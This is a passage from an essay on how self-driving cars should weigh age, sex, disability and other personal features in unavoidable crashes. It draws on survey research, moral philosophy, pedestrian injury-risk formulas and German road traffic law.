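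Under all three theories, sex is not a reason to save someone, but the utilitarian and contractualist verdicts depend on Savulescu and colleagues' assumption that the lives of men and women have broadly equal future value. Women live about five years longer on average, so a utilitarian who counted every expected year would have a small reason to save the woman. Rejecting sex as a reason therefore relies partly on ignoring small differences.

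The intensive care survey offers some support for ignoring small differences. Respondents had to decide which of two infants would get treatment. They usually favoured the one who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was as small as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that age might work the same way, so that a 10-year-old would take priority over an 80-year-old but not over a 20-year-old.

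People may have more than one reason for preferring to save the young. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, imagines a choice between a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years. A utilitarian has no reason to favour either one, yet the public in his surveys strongly favoured the younger person, possibly because that person has had less life so far and so deserves more. A designer who wants to use age would have to decide whether to count years left or years already lived, since the two give different answers in this case.

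The dispute about disability is largely factual. Many people, including doctors, assume that disabled people's lives go worse. But disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled. If the assumption is wrong, the utilitarian case for preferring to spare non-disabled people fails. Savulescu now sees a strong argument for equal consideration of people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. He gives permanent unconsciousness as the clear case in which disability should matter, but this exception has little relevance to driving, since pedestrians are conscious.

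Preferences based on race or religion fail more than one test. A preference that depends only on skin colour fails at the first stage, because no one disputes that skin colour is no reason to let someone die. Kantian ethics rules out sorting people by race or religion at all. Utilitarians have no reason to consider either in itself, because neither makes a person's well-being count for less. Nobody behind the veil of ignorance would accept a rule favouring the majority's race or religion, since they might turn out to belong to the minority. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that no reasonable ethical framework could justify these preferences, so their popularity is irrelevant.

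### Asking first which features should matter

CREP screens preferences after people express them. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) instead began by asking people which features ought to matter, then collected preferences about only those features.

They studied kidney exchange. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is not a medical match. An exchange pools these pairs so that a donor can give to another pair's patient, and their own patient gets a kidney in return. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. When several sets tie, it picks one for reasons unrelated to the patients.

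Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people recruited online to name four features that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as a feature that should count and 10 times as one that should not. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept only these three, because the next most popular feature, having dependants, had just 18 mentions in favour. Most people did not consider race acceptable, and the researchers left it out.

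Another 289 people then compared fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and every respondent judged all 28. The researchers turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games:

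P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Here p_i and p_j are the two patients' scores. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical 70-year-old scored 0.07. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the younger patient about 93% of the time (1/1.07).

These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly. If everyone slightly preferred the younger patient, the ratio between the scores would be enormous. This is one reason not to copy such scores into a cost function as if they measured the value of a life.

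Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because they had never asked anyone to weigh one patient against two. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that achieve that number.

Even so, the scores made a large difference. In 20 simulations of five years each, both the original and the new software found matches for about 62% of pairs. But the new software matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst, while the original treated all profiles about equally. Almost all of the change affected patients in pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order hardly altered the results, so the ranking mattered far more than the exact values. A preference that only breaks ties can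 decide who gets help when ties are common, so designers should not assume it is harmless.

Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their online respondents may not represent the public, and the instructions gave age as an example, which probably made people more likely to name it. The researchers also warn that omitting race stops the software from learning to use it directly but still allows subtler, hidden bias. This bias can enter through a proxy, a permitted input that reveals a forbidden one. A car that ignores race but uses clothing or neighbourhood might still treat racial groups differently. Judgements about permitted features can also be prejudiced. Respondents who marked down the heavy drinker may have been judging his character as well as his prospects.

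The list of acceptable features comes from a poll, so a prejudice that most people consider respectable would pass. CREP's theories could help identify some of these prejudices. The two methods work well together. Researchers could ask the public which features should count, test that list against several theories, and only then collect preferences about the remaining features, with equal treatment as one of the options.

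### Do public preferences count at all?

The bioethicist John Harris thinks the whole enterprise is mistaken. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine researchers: they find out what the public prefers, claim that cars programmed to follow those preferences have the best solutions, treat the public's agreement as moral licence, and conclude that cars may spare some people and condemn others. Harris argues that the experiment fails at every step. In a passage that Savulescu and colleagues quote, he calls the idea that mere preference might decide who is to die "outrageous in the extreme".

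The argument is serious despite the invective. Resolving a moral dilemma requires reasons that weigh the circumstances against one another, and a count of clicks contains no reasons. The agreement of millions of website visitors also cannot replace the consent of the pedestrian whom the car hits.

Savulescu agrees that a solution needs reasons but denies that preferences are therefore irrelevant. He first argues that designers cannot get instructions from moral theory alone, because theorists disagree. Utilitarians would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, some of their opponents would not, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Ethical theories also rely on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, and experiments suggest that framing effects influence philosophers' intuitions too. Savulescu and colleagues warn that excluding the public would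 replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

Savulescu and colleagues also appeal to democracy, arguing that matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour because people have to live with the cars. Polling people about illustrated crash victims gives them a role in making the policy, but elections, consultations and citizens' juries already do this better. Savulescu and colleagues also accept that an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public took part in making it.

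Harris's objection succeeds against programming a car directly from survey results. It is less effective against CREP, which also requires that theories support a preference, but that requirement makes CREP's choice of theories more important.

### Who chooses the theories and the judges

In the worked example, two of the three theories, utilitarianism and contractualism, tend to give the same answer. Savulescu and colleagues present this agreement as support for a policy. But they also mention a psychological study in which people choosing from behind a veil of ignorance often made much the same choices as utilitarians. If the two theories are likely to agree anyway, their agreement is weaker evidence for the policy than agreement between independent theories would be.

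The role of public opinion in the example also varies. The theories overrule it on whether sex should count, but on whether numbers should count, one complaint against the strict Kantian view is that it conflicts with popular opinion. Savulescu and colleagues allow deliberators to give popular theories more weight, but a procedure that can revise either a theory or an intuition needs a rule for choosing which to revise. Savulescu concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how to make that choice, and adds that a complete exercise would need more than three theories.

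A designer can find out how much this matters by changing which theories are on the panel. The preference for saving more lives holds as long as the panel includes utilitarianism or contractualism. The preference for women fails under every theory in the table, with the small caveat about life expectancy. The verdict on age is much less stable. Harris has defended a "fair innings" view, on which everyone has an equal claim to be saved until they reach about 70, so a 10-year-old and a 60-year-old would have the same claim. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that death is worse once people have invested in their lives but not yet seen the results. Savulescu points out that arguments like this would give the highest priority to people in their thirties or forties. A car designed on that basis might save a parent rather than a six-year-old, the reverse of what most visitors to the Moral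 Machine chose.

The panel could even approve a preference that most people disown. Savulescu and colleagues did not test social status, but the argument for favouring the young is that they have more life ahead of them. Homeless people die much younger than others on average, so the same argument would favour an executive over a homeless person of the same age. It would also count against Black Americans, whose life expectancy is lower than that of white Americans. A utilitarian can answer that a policy of sacrificing the disadvantaged would cause fear and resentment that outweigh any gain. A contractualist can answer that people behind the veil would want to protect whoever is worst off. These are good answers, but each depends on a particular reading of the theory, which somebody has to choose.

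The choice of judges matters for similar reasons. A panel of non-disabled experts may overestimate how bad it is to be disabled and then find that utilitarianism supports their assumption. CREP includes marginalised groups among its deliberators, which should help, provided these groups can influence the choice of theories and not only comment on the result.

The choice of theories and judges decides some outcomes in advance, especially for age. This is true of any method, including one where an engineer sets the weights alone. With CREP, a critic can at least see which theory or factual claim supports each decision, as long as the designers publish this information. They should also publish what happens to the decisions when they add or remove a theory.

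### Intuitions that evolution explains

Screening out framing effects discredits a judgement by explaining what caused it. Philosophers call this debunking, and some have tried to apply it to much larger parts of morality. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The second is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to whether the belief is true. The conclusion is that the person is not justified in holding the belief, just as someone who settles a question by tossing a coin is not justified in being confident in the answer. But a debunked belief may still be true, and there may be other good reasons for it.

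Evolution is the most discussed of these processes. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, sums up the charge as "you just believe what you do because you evolved to". The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have used this charge to defend utilitarianism. Many people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters, but that killing by pulling a switch is too recent to provoke one. Singer concludes that the difference between pushing and switching does not matter morally. If this argument works, a designer could use it to dismiss people's reluctance to swerve into a bystander and keep only their preference for saving more lives.

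Kahane replies that the argument is hard to limit to a few intuitions. Evolution also explains why people care about their relatives, and concern for strangers may be a reasoned extension of that. If the original concern is suspect, the extension should be too, which would leave utilitarianism without its own foundation. Evolution can also explain why people think pain is bad. The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed versions of the argument that cover all moral beliefs or even all beliefs about value. A debunker who wants to discard only a few intuitions has to explain why the argument doesn't also discredit the rest.

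The argument also assumes that moral truths exist independently of human attitudes and that evolution could have led people to miss them. If values instead come from what people care about, it makes little sense to object that evolution shaped what they care about.

Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, thinks selective debunking is possible with a stricter test. To debunk an intuition, we need good reason to believe that a particular process caused it and would have done so even if the intuition were false. The mere possibility of such a process is not enough. A jury with fingerprints and DNA evidence can convict even though a perfect conspiracy would have produced the same evidence, because the jury has no reason to suspect a conspiracy.

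One of Cosker-Rowland's examples is relevant to the public's preference for sparing people who cross legally. Communities that value punishing rule-breakers for its own sake probably keep their agreements better, so evolution would favour the feeling that rule-breakers deserve punishment, whether or not they do. A designer who gives jaywalkers less protection because they "deserve it" relies on that feeling. Other reasons for giving them less protection might survive this objection, such as the idea that people who create a danger should bear more of it. Deterrence is less promising, since few pedestrians are likely to change how they cross because of what a car would do in an extremely rare crash.

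An evolutionary explanation also weakens an argument CREP relies on. Savulescu and colleagues regard agreement across cultures as additional support for an intuition that has passed the screen for bias. But Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that if evolution gave everyone an attitude, they would all have it even if it were unjustified. Their agreement would therefore be no evidence that it is justified. If evolution explains why people in so many countries would save the young, the number of countries adds little support for that intuition. Parfit did not think the explanation counted against the attitude itself, which remains an open question.

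Trusting an intuition because it helped our ancestors survive would be equally wrong. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and loyalty to one's own group at strangers' expense may have been one of them. Usefulness for survival is better evidence when an intuition includes a factual judgement. Kahane accepts the common view that evolution made human perception fairly reliable, since animals that misjudged their surroundings tended to die. The urge to slow down near a small child, for example, rests partly on a prediction about what the child will do, which designers can check against crash records and recordings of pedestrians.

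## Deciding what a person's age, sex or body may be used for

A car that slows near a six-year-old because six-year-olds run into the road uses the child's age to predict movement. Its software could also use age to estimate how badly a collision would injure the child, or to count the child's life for more than an adult's. Each of these three uses needs its own justification, so a designer who has decided that age matters still has to decide which of them to allow.

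### Predicting movement, predicting injury, ranking lives

Using a person's age, sex or body to predict how they will move is usually sound, because engineers can check the prediction against recordings. If the prediction is worrying, the car normally slows down or leaves more room, which protects the person and delays everyone else by a few seconds.

The evidence is more mixed for older pedestrians. *Qualitative Field Observation of Pedestrian Injury Hotspots* cites research suggesting that they may overestimate their own walking speed and misjudge how soon a car will arrive, but also studies in which they were more cautious and obeyed signals more often. Age is therefore a rough guide, and the car can often do better by watching the person. If someone has taken three seconds to cross half a lane, the software can estimate their walking speed from that instead of from their apparent age.

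An accurate prediction can still perpetuate unfair treatment. Suppose drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, who learn to wait until the road is clear. A model trained on recordings of those streets could correctly predict that a Black pedestrian will stay on the kerb. A car that relied on this prediction wouldn't slow down, and the pedestrian would have one more reason to wait.

Using these traits to predict injury is more contentious. The same impact can kill one person and bruise another, so a car that ignores the difference may cause deaths it could have avoided. But when two people are at risk, steering away from the more fragile one can mean steering towards the sturdier one, who has done nothing to deserve the added risk.

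Prejudice is easiest to introduce when software ranks lives, because no observation can expose or correct it. Crash records can show that a 75-year-old is more likely to die than a 30-year-old, but not that either death matters more. Serious arguments support some rankings, such as ranking by age, but a designer who thinks more highly of executives than of homeless people can also turn that opinion into a number.

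In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose software that gives each road user a "claim" on the car, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them, and a separate "valence", which ranks them by who they are. They leave open which characteristics should affect valence, and note that the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by personal features would leave little more than broad types such as cyclist and pedestrian.

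This separation helps people who review the software. If a planner stores a single severity number for each person, a reviewer can't tell whether a high number for a child means that children are fragile or that their lives count for more.

### How speed and age change the risk of death

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, give a formula for the chance that a pedestrian dies when the front of a vehicle hits them. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. They used 202 recent crashes and weighted them to match national figures, because their databases contained too many severe cases. The formula is

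P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = −3.280 + 0.123 (speed − 42.79) + 0.047 (bonnet height − 85.25) + 0.319 (sex − 0.59) + 0.030 (age − 42.42)

Speed is in kilometres per hour, bonnet height is the height of the bonnet's front edge in centimetres, and sex is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The numbers subtracted are the sample averages. A further term, for speed and bonnet height together, rounds to zero. For a woman hit by a vehicle with a 90 cm bonnet edge, the formula gives these risks of death:

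| Impact speed | Aged 30 | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (19 mph) | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 18.2% | 46.2% |

Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h reduces the older woman's risk almost as much as being 45 years younger would. Raising the bonnet from typical car height to typical pickup height increases the estimated risk of death from 2.7% to 12%, although the sample is too small to be confident about that increase. The evidence is firmer for serious or fatal injuries, where the risk at 56 km/h is 52% with the car's bonnet height and 91% with the pickup's.

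The effect of age on deaths is also uncertain. The best estimate is that each extra year of age raises the odds of dying by 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 7%. Older data support a substantial effect. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) analysed 422 American pedestrians hit between 1994 and 1998. A 70-year-old had about the same risk of dying as a 30-year-old hit by a vehicle going 10.4 mph faster (confidence interval 5.4 to 15.4 mph).

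*When Pedestrian Crossings Become Danger Zones* (Pavol, Topalis and colleagues, 2025) attributes older pedestrians' severe injuries to gradual physical changes and existing illnesses. Age stands in for frailty, which a car can't detect, and some 75-year-olds are less frail than some 60-year-olds.

Neither the formula nor Tefft's analysis covers young children. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16, partly because a child's height changes where the vehicle strikes. Tefft excluded children under 15 because only five of the 126 in the data had died, too few to analyse.

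Other studies disagree about the risk to children. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues on Waymo's website, examined 3,112 German pedestrians hit by passenger vehicles. Children had a higher risk of injury than young adults, and the oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury. But *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* puts the death risk of children under ten hit by cars at 0.36 times that of people in their twenties. This may be because small children tend to walk where traffic is slow.

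These data don't settle whether a car is more likely to kill a child than an adult at the same speed, though many people assume it is. The way children move is a stronger reason for cars to slow down near them.

Schubert and colleagues include the pedestrian's age and sex in their models, and they want their results to inform both the development of self-driving cars and the evaluation of the cars' safety. Using age in a safety study is much less controversial than letting a car use it to choose a path, and the study doesn't show that Waymo's cars use age this way.

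### Two pedestrians

In this illustrative example, a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop in time and has two paths left. On path A it has a 30% chance of hitting a woman of 75, and on path B a 50% chance of hitting a woman of 30. Those chances are invented, but the injury risks come from Monfort and Mueller's formulas, again with a 90 cm bonnet edge. The car takes the path with the lower score.

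| What the planner counts | Path A (aged 75) | Path B (aged 30) | Car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, using each woman's own risk (20% and 6%) | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.030 | B |
| Deaths, using one average risk (13%) | 0.30 × 0.13 = 0.039 | 0.50 × 0.13 = 0.065 | A |
| Years of life lost, with 12 and 50 years remaining | 0.060 × 12 = 0.72 | 0.030 × 50 = 1.5 | A |
| Serious or fatal injuries, using each woman's own risk (81% and 54%) | 0.30 × 0.81 = 0.24 | 0.50 × 0.54 = 0.27 | A |

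A planner that uses age only to predict deaths protects the older woman, but it would protect the younger one if it also counted the years of life each woman has left. "Taking age into account" could therefore describe either of two opposite policies.

Ignoring age isn't neutral either. A car that uses one average risk of death for everyone avoids the likelier collision and takes path A. If the age-specific risks are right, that choice leads to six deaths in every hundred such events instead of three.

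The result for serious injuries shows a problem with simply counting deaths, the apparent alternative to the second row. If hit, the older woman is more than three times as likely as the younger woman to die, but only one and a half times as likely to suffer a serious or fatal injury. The higher injury risk isn't enough to outweigh the greater chance of hitting the younger woman. The car's choice therefore depends on how the designer defines harm, even when the planner treats everyone's injuries as equally bad.

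The choice of path also depends on the effect of age, which is uncertain. If each year of age raised the odds of death by less than about 1.3%, instead of 3%, a planner that counts deaths would switch to path A. Monfort and Mueller's data can't rule out an effect that small.

Braking matters more than any of these factors. If the car can slow to 40 km/h before impact, even path A would result in only about 0.02 expected deaths, fewer than path B at 50 km/h.

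### Sex, size and the design of cars

Knowing a pedestrian's sex does very little to help a planner predict whether they will die. In Monfort and Mueller's sample, men's odds of death were 1.38 times women's, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 6.42, so either sex could be much more vulnerable. The risk of particular injuries may differ by sex. According to *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, a study of small robots and vehicles hitting people, women under 40 have 1.68 times men's risk of a broken shin.

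Men have a higher death rate as pedestrians, but that rate reflects more than injury risk. *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates* separates it into how much people walk in traffic, how likely they are to have a crash, and how likely the crash is to kill them. Only the last is injury risk. *Investigating the Risk Factors Associated with Injury Severity in Pedestrian Crashes*, a study of Santiago, suggests that men are in more crashes because they take more risks. If so, the difference is in how people move, which a car can observe as a particular man crosses.

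The evidence of a sex difference is much stronger for people inside vehicles, which would matter if a self-driving car had to choose which of two other vehicles to hit. In *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) studied American crashes between 2000 and 2022 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They built 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types, and controlled for factors such as seat belts, body size and crash severity.

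Women had significantly higher odds of injury than men in 39 models, and men had significantly higher odds in none. In frontal crashes, women's odds of at least a moderate injury were 1.46 times men's. The odds of death did not differ significantly in any type of crash. The researchers had to estimate at least one relevant piece of data for about 68% of the occupants, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

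Part of women's extra risk comes from which vehicles they drive and how those vehicles crash. Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, tried to isolate the part due to physiology. In the initial comparison, women were 20 to 28% more likely than men to die in a crash and 37 to 73% more likely to be seriously injured, according to the European Transport Safety Council's summary, *US study says vehicle choice and crash differences help explain greater injury* (2021). But more than 20% of the men had crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than 5% of the women, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Small Cars Could be Behind Higher Female Crash Injury Rates, Study Finds*.

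Automotive Fleet's *IIHS explores crash injury disparities in men and women* reports that men and women in similar crashes had about the same odds of head and chest injuries. Women were still twice as likely to suffer moderate injuries, mostly to the lower leg and foot. Similarly, *Examination of Crash Injury Risk as a Function of Occupant Demographics* (Dalmotas, Chouinard and colleagues, 2024) found that women's odds were 33.9% higher than men's for injuries that were at least moderate, but only 4.5% higher for those that were at least serious.

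Crash testing may explain some of what remains. IIHS acknowledges in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* that its frontal tests and the American government's used a dummy the size of an average man. NHTSA announced that the government has since approved an advanced female dummy. But the male dummy isn't a complete explanation. In IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), Jermakian says that current testing programmes have helped women as much as men, though women's leg injuries need more investigation.

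The gap in deaths between women and men has shrunk as cars have improved. NHTSA estimates that in comparable crashes, women in the front seats of vehicles from model years 1960 to 1999 were 19.9% more likely to die than men. For model years 2015 to 2020, the estimate is 2.9%, which is not statistically significant. But among drivers aged 65 to 96, DiSabatino (2022) found that women have a lower risk of death than men.

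In 2014, Goodall quoted an older estimate that a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same crash. He pointed out that a car with facial recognition could use such figures, and expected many people to find this disturbing. If an engineer had put that figure into a planner, cars would now steer towards men because of a difference that has nearly disappeared. A designer who wants to protect women's legs should improve the footwell and leave sex out of the planner.

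The popular preference about body size conflicts with the injury data. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to save fit characters over large ones. But a body mass index of 30 or more often goes with a significantly higher risk of injury, especially in frontal crashes, according to NHTSA's summary of Craig and colleagues' results. For people in cars, minimising injury would therefore tend to protect the larger person, so nobody can defend the preference for fit people as a rough way of preventing injuries.

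### Disability, skin colour and social status

A blanket rule against using personal features would make cars more dangerous for some disabled people. A wheelchair user may be unable to step back onto the kerb and may sit low enough for a parked car to hide them. A blind pedestrian may not notice that a car is edging forward. An autonomous car has to recognise these differences to predict movement properly, and the law often requires extra care.

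There is much less evidence for predicting injuries to disabled people. Monfort and Mueller's formula contains no term for disability, and a wheelchair user's seated height could change which part of the body the bonnet strikes. Until someone measures this, a designer should assume that the risk is at least as high as for other pedestrians. None of this justifies giving a disabled person's life less weight.

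A car has no sound reason to expect people to move differently because of their skin colour, and skin colour doesn't change how bones break. If crash records showed that one racial group died more often at the same impact speed, a designer should look for the cause. The cause might be slow ambulances in some areas, for example, which a planner could allow for without using anyone's skin colour. Test engineers may need to record skin colour to check whether a car treats people equally, but the car doesn't need that information to drive.

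Social status is mostly visible through clothing. A dark coat can matter for safety because it makes a pedestrian harder for other drivers to see at night, but its price is irrelevant. Status might also correlate with health, though a planner that relied on this would be guessing a stranger's medical condition from their clothes. If a homeless person is in poor health, they may be more likely to die from a given impact, so a planner that minimised deaths would protect them over an executive. A planner that tried to save the most remaining years of life might do the opposite.

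### The helmet problem

Even accurate injury predictions can produce decisions that seem unfair. Goodall imagines a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists. If it minimises injury, it will hit the one wearing a helmet. Likewise, it will hit a car with a good safety rating rather than one with a poor rating. The philosopher Patrick Lin has discussed the same problem. Goodall objects that this targets people who paid for safety and spares those who didn't. He also quotes an estimate that a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one in the same crash, so the car would hit the sober driver to protect the drunk one.

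This can cancel out a helmet's benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision kills 10% of riders without helmets and 6% of those with them. If neither rider has a helmet and the car chooses at random, each has a 5% chance of dying. If one puts on a helmet, the car always hits that rider, whose chance of dying rises to 6% while the other rider's falls to zero.

A defender of minimising harm can accept this result. If a car must hit either a helmeted rider or a bare-headed one, always hitting the helmeted rider kills six people per hundred crashes, while choosing at random kills eight. A rider who didn't know which of the two they would be should prefer the lower total. But real riders do know, and this policy would target the helmeted rider because of a precaution they took to protect themselves.

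Another objection, that riders would stop wearing helmets, is weaker than it sounds. Crashes in which a car chooses between two motorcyclists are so rare that a helmet would still be well worth wearing for ordinary crashes. Some riders might misjudge the odds after a widely reported case, but the unfairness would remain even if riders kept wearing helmets.

A designer could ignore individual equipment and use only the average risk for each type of road user. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022), in *Safe speeds*, estimated the closing speed with an oncoming car at which the risk of serious injury reaches 10%. It was 29 km/h for pedestrians, 44 for cyclists, 48 for motorcyclists and 112 for car drivers. These averages support Goodall's proposal to protect vulnerable road users first, and using them would prevent a motorcyclist from gaining priority by riding without a helmet. But Lübbe and colleagues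 attribute the differences between groups partly to protective equipment, so a group's use of such equipment would still lower its members' priority.

The car could also treat a rider's lack of protection only as a reason for extra care. It could leave a bare-headed rider more room whenever the road is wide enough, without taking any from the rider with the helmet. This works for most everyday driving, but not when more room for one rider means less for the other. Goodall proposes that the car brake and evade when its rules can't resolve a conflict.

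Ignoring individual helmets seems the best of these policies. In principle, it could lead to two more deaths per hundred dilemmas, using the numbers above, but such dilemmas are very rare and the car would sometimes misjudge who was protected anyway.

A planner that minimises deaths would hit the 30-year-old on path B because her stronger body makes her more likely to survive, much as the helmet does for the rider. She can't change her age, so the worry about incentives doesn't apply to her. Someone who objects to the helmet case only because of incentives can therefore let a planner use age to predict injury, but anyone who thinks it unfair to target the sturdier person should object in both cases.

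### A question to ask before using a feature

Before adding a personal feature to a planner, the designer can ask whether it would still matter if two people moved the same way and a collision would injure them equally.

Wilk's *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) describes a dilemma from Lin in which a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. How either of them moves no longer matters, because the car will hit one of them regardless. If the impact would also injure them equally, anyone who still wants to save the girl is ranking lives by age. They should have to defend that openly, including against the age discrimination laws Wilk raises.

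The age of a six-year-old at the kerb matters only because of other facts. The designer should use those facts directly wherever the car can measure them, such as walking speed, height and distance from the road.

A feature may matter only because it changes the injury, as a helmet does, but that doesn't settle whether the car may use it in every situation. Steering towards the person wearing the helmet is hard to justify. For helmets, and for a young pedestrian's stronger bones, the designer still has to decide whether the car may use the difference only to take more care or also to choose whom to endanger.

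## What the law forbids and what it requires

German law requires self-driving cars to take extra care around children and older people. But if a car can't avoid endangering someone's life, it may not use age to decide whom to endanger.

### The ethics commission and Rule 9

Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Its members included lawyers and philosophers, and Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The commission published its rules in 2017. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines the rules about unavoidable crashes.

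Rule 7 places human life above animals and property. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" and lists age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims, which means treating one person's death as justified because it saves others. Under the same rule, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

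The commission could not agree on how these statements fit together. Suppose a car can't stop and will hit three people unless it swerves and hits one. The commission's report contains an argument for swerving that resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance. On this argument, if a policy of swerving lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the person who eventually dies.

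The report's argument against swerving comes from a Constitutional Court ruling on hijacked planes. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. The commission therefore refused to say that a car may kill one person to save several. It did allow that minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger, though it admitted that its experts disagreed.

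On that view, a car heading for a crowd in the road could perhaps steer to hit fewer of them, but it could not mount the pavement and hit a bystander. Most drivers in the Osnabrück experiments did mount the pavement and hit a bystander to save a group.

### What parliament kept

Parliament wrote some of these rules into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Section 1e(2) (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car will endanger human lives whichever way it goes, the system must not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

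| Commission's rule | What the 2021 act and 2022 decree contain |
|---|---|
| Human life comes before animals and property | The same rule |
| No distinction by personal features | The same rule, for unavoidable danger to life |
| No offsetting of victims | Nothing |
| Reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable | A general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
| No sacrificing of uninvolved people | Only a ban on ranking them below the car's occupants |

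The act doesn't define "personal characteristics". The government's explanation of its bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021) gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples. Since these are only examples, skin colour and social status almost certainly count too.

It is less clear whether obeying traffic law is a personal characteristic, a question Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) raise in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. If it is, a car must not favour someone crossing legally over a jaywalker, although about half of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted it to. Crossing on red is an action, unlike age or sex, but the act's wording doesn't settle the question.

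Experts also disagree about whether the act allows the number of people at risk to affect a car's decision. Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the ethics commission, find it plausible that the act follows the commission and the Constitutional Court in rejecting the offsetting of one life against another. Kirchmair thinks parliament left the decision to manufacturers. An engineer who has to program a choice between three people and one can't find the answer in the act's text.

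A year later, the government added a rule about passengers in response to a Mercedes representative, who had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's decree, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a car that can save its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside must not give those people's protection lower priority than that of its occupants.

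Under this rule, a manufacturer may treat everyone equally or give priority to people outside the car, but it may not give priority to those who buy or hire its cars. That seems sensible, because manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their customers, and pedestrians have no say in the sale.

### Age as a reason to take care

German traffic rules also require drivers to pay attention to age. Under Section 3(2a) of the Road Traffic Regulations (StVO), drivers must behave so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The Road Traffic Act requires self-driving cars to obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers, so a self-driving car that treated a six-year-old at the kerb exactly like an adult could break the law.

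The 2022 decree adds more specific duties. The car must predict what the people around it will do and adapt its speed in places such as the road outside a school. The German federal government explains that a place is unsuitable for a car to operate in if the car can't follow a traffic rule there. By that logic, a car that can't recognise children shouldn't drive where it is likely to meet them.

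Many school-zone rules achieve something similar without requiring a judgement about any individual. In California, the limit for passing a school is generally 25 mph while children are arriving or leaving. The rule uses place and time as a proxy for age, which is easy to program but doesn't help a child playing in the street three blocks away on a Sunday. California also requires drivers to give way to blind pedestrians who carry a white cane or use a guide dog, so a car there has to recognise a sign of disability.

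The German duty of care and the ban on weighting apply at different moments, so they don't contradict each other. While the car can still avoid the danger, it must detect that the person at the kerb is a child and slow down. If its brakes fail and it is bound to hit either the child or an adult, it may no longer use age to choose between them.

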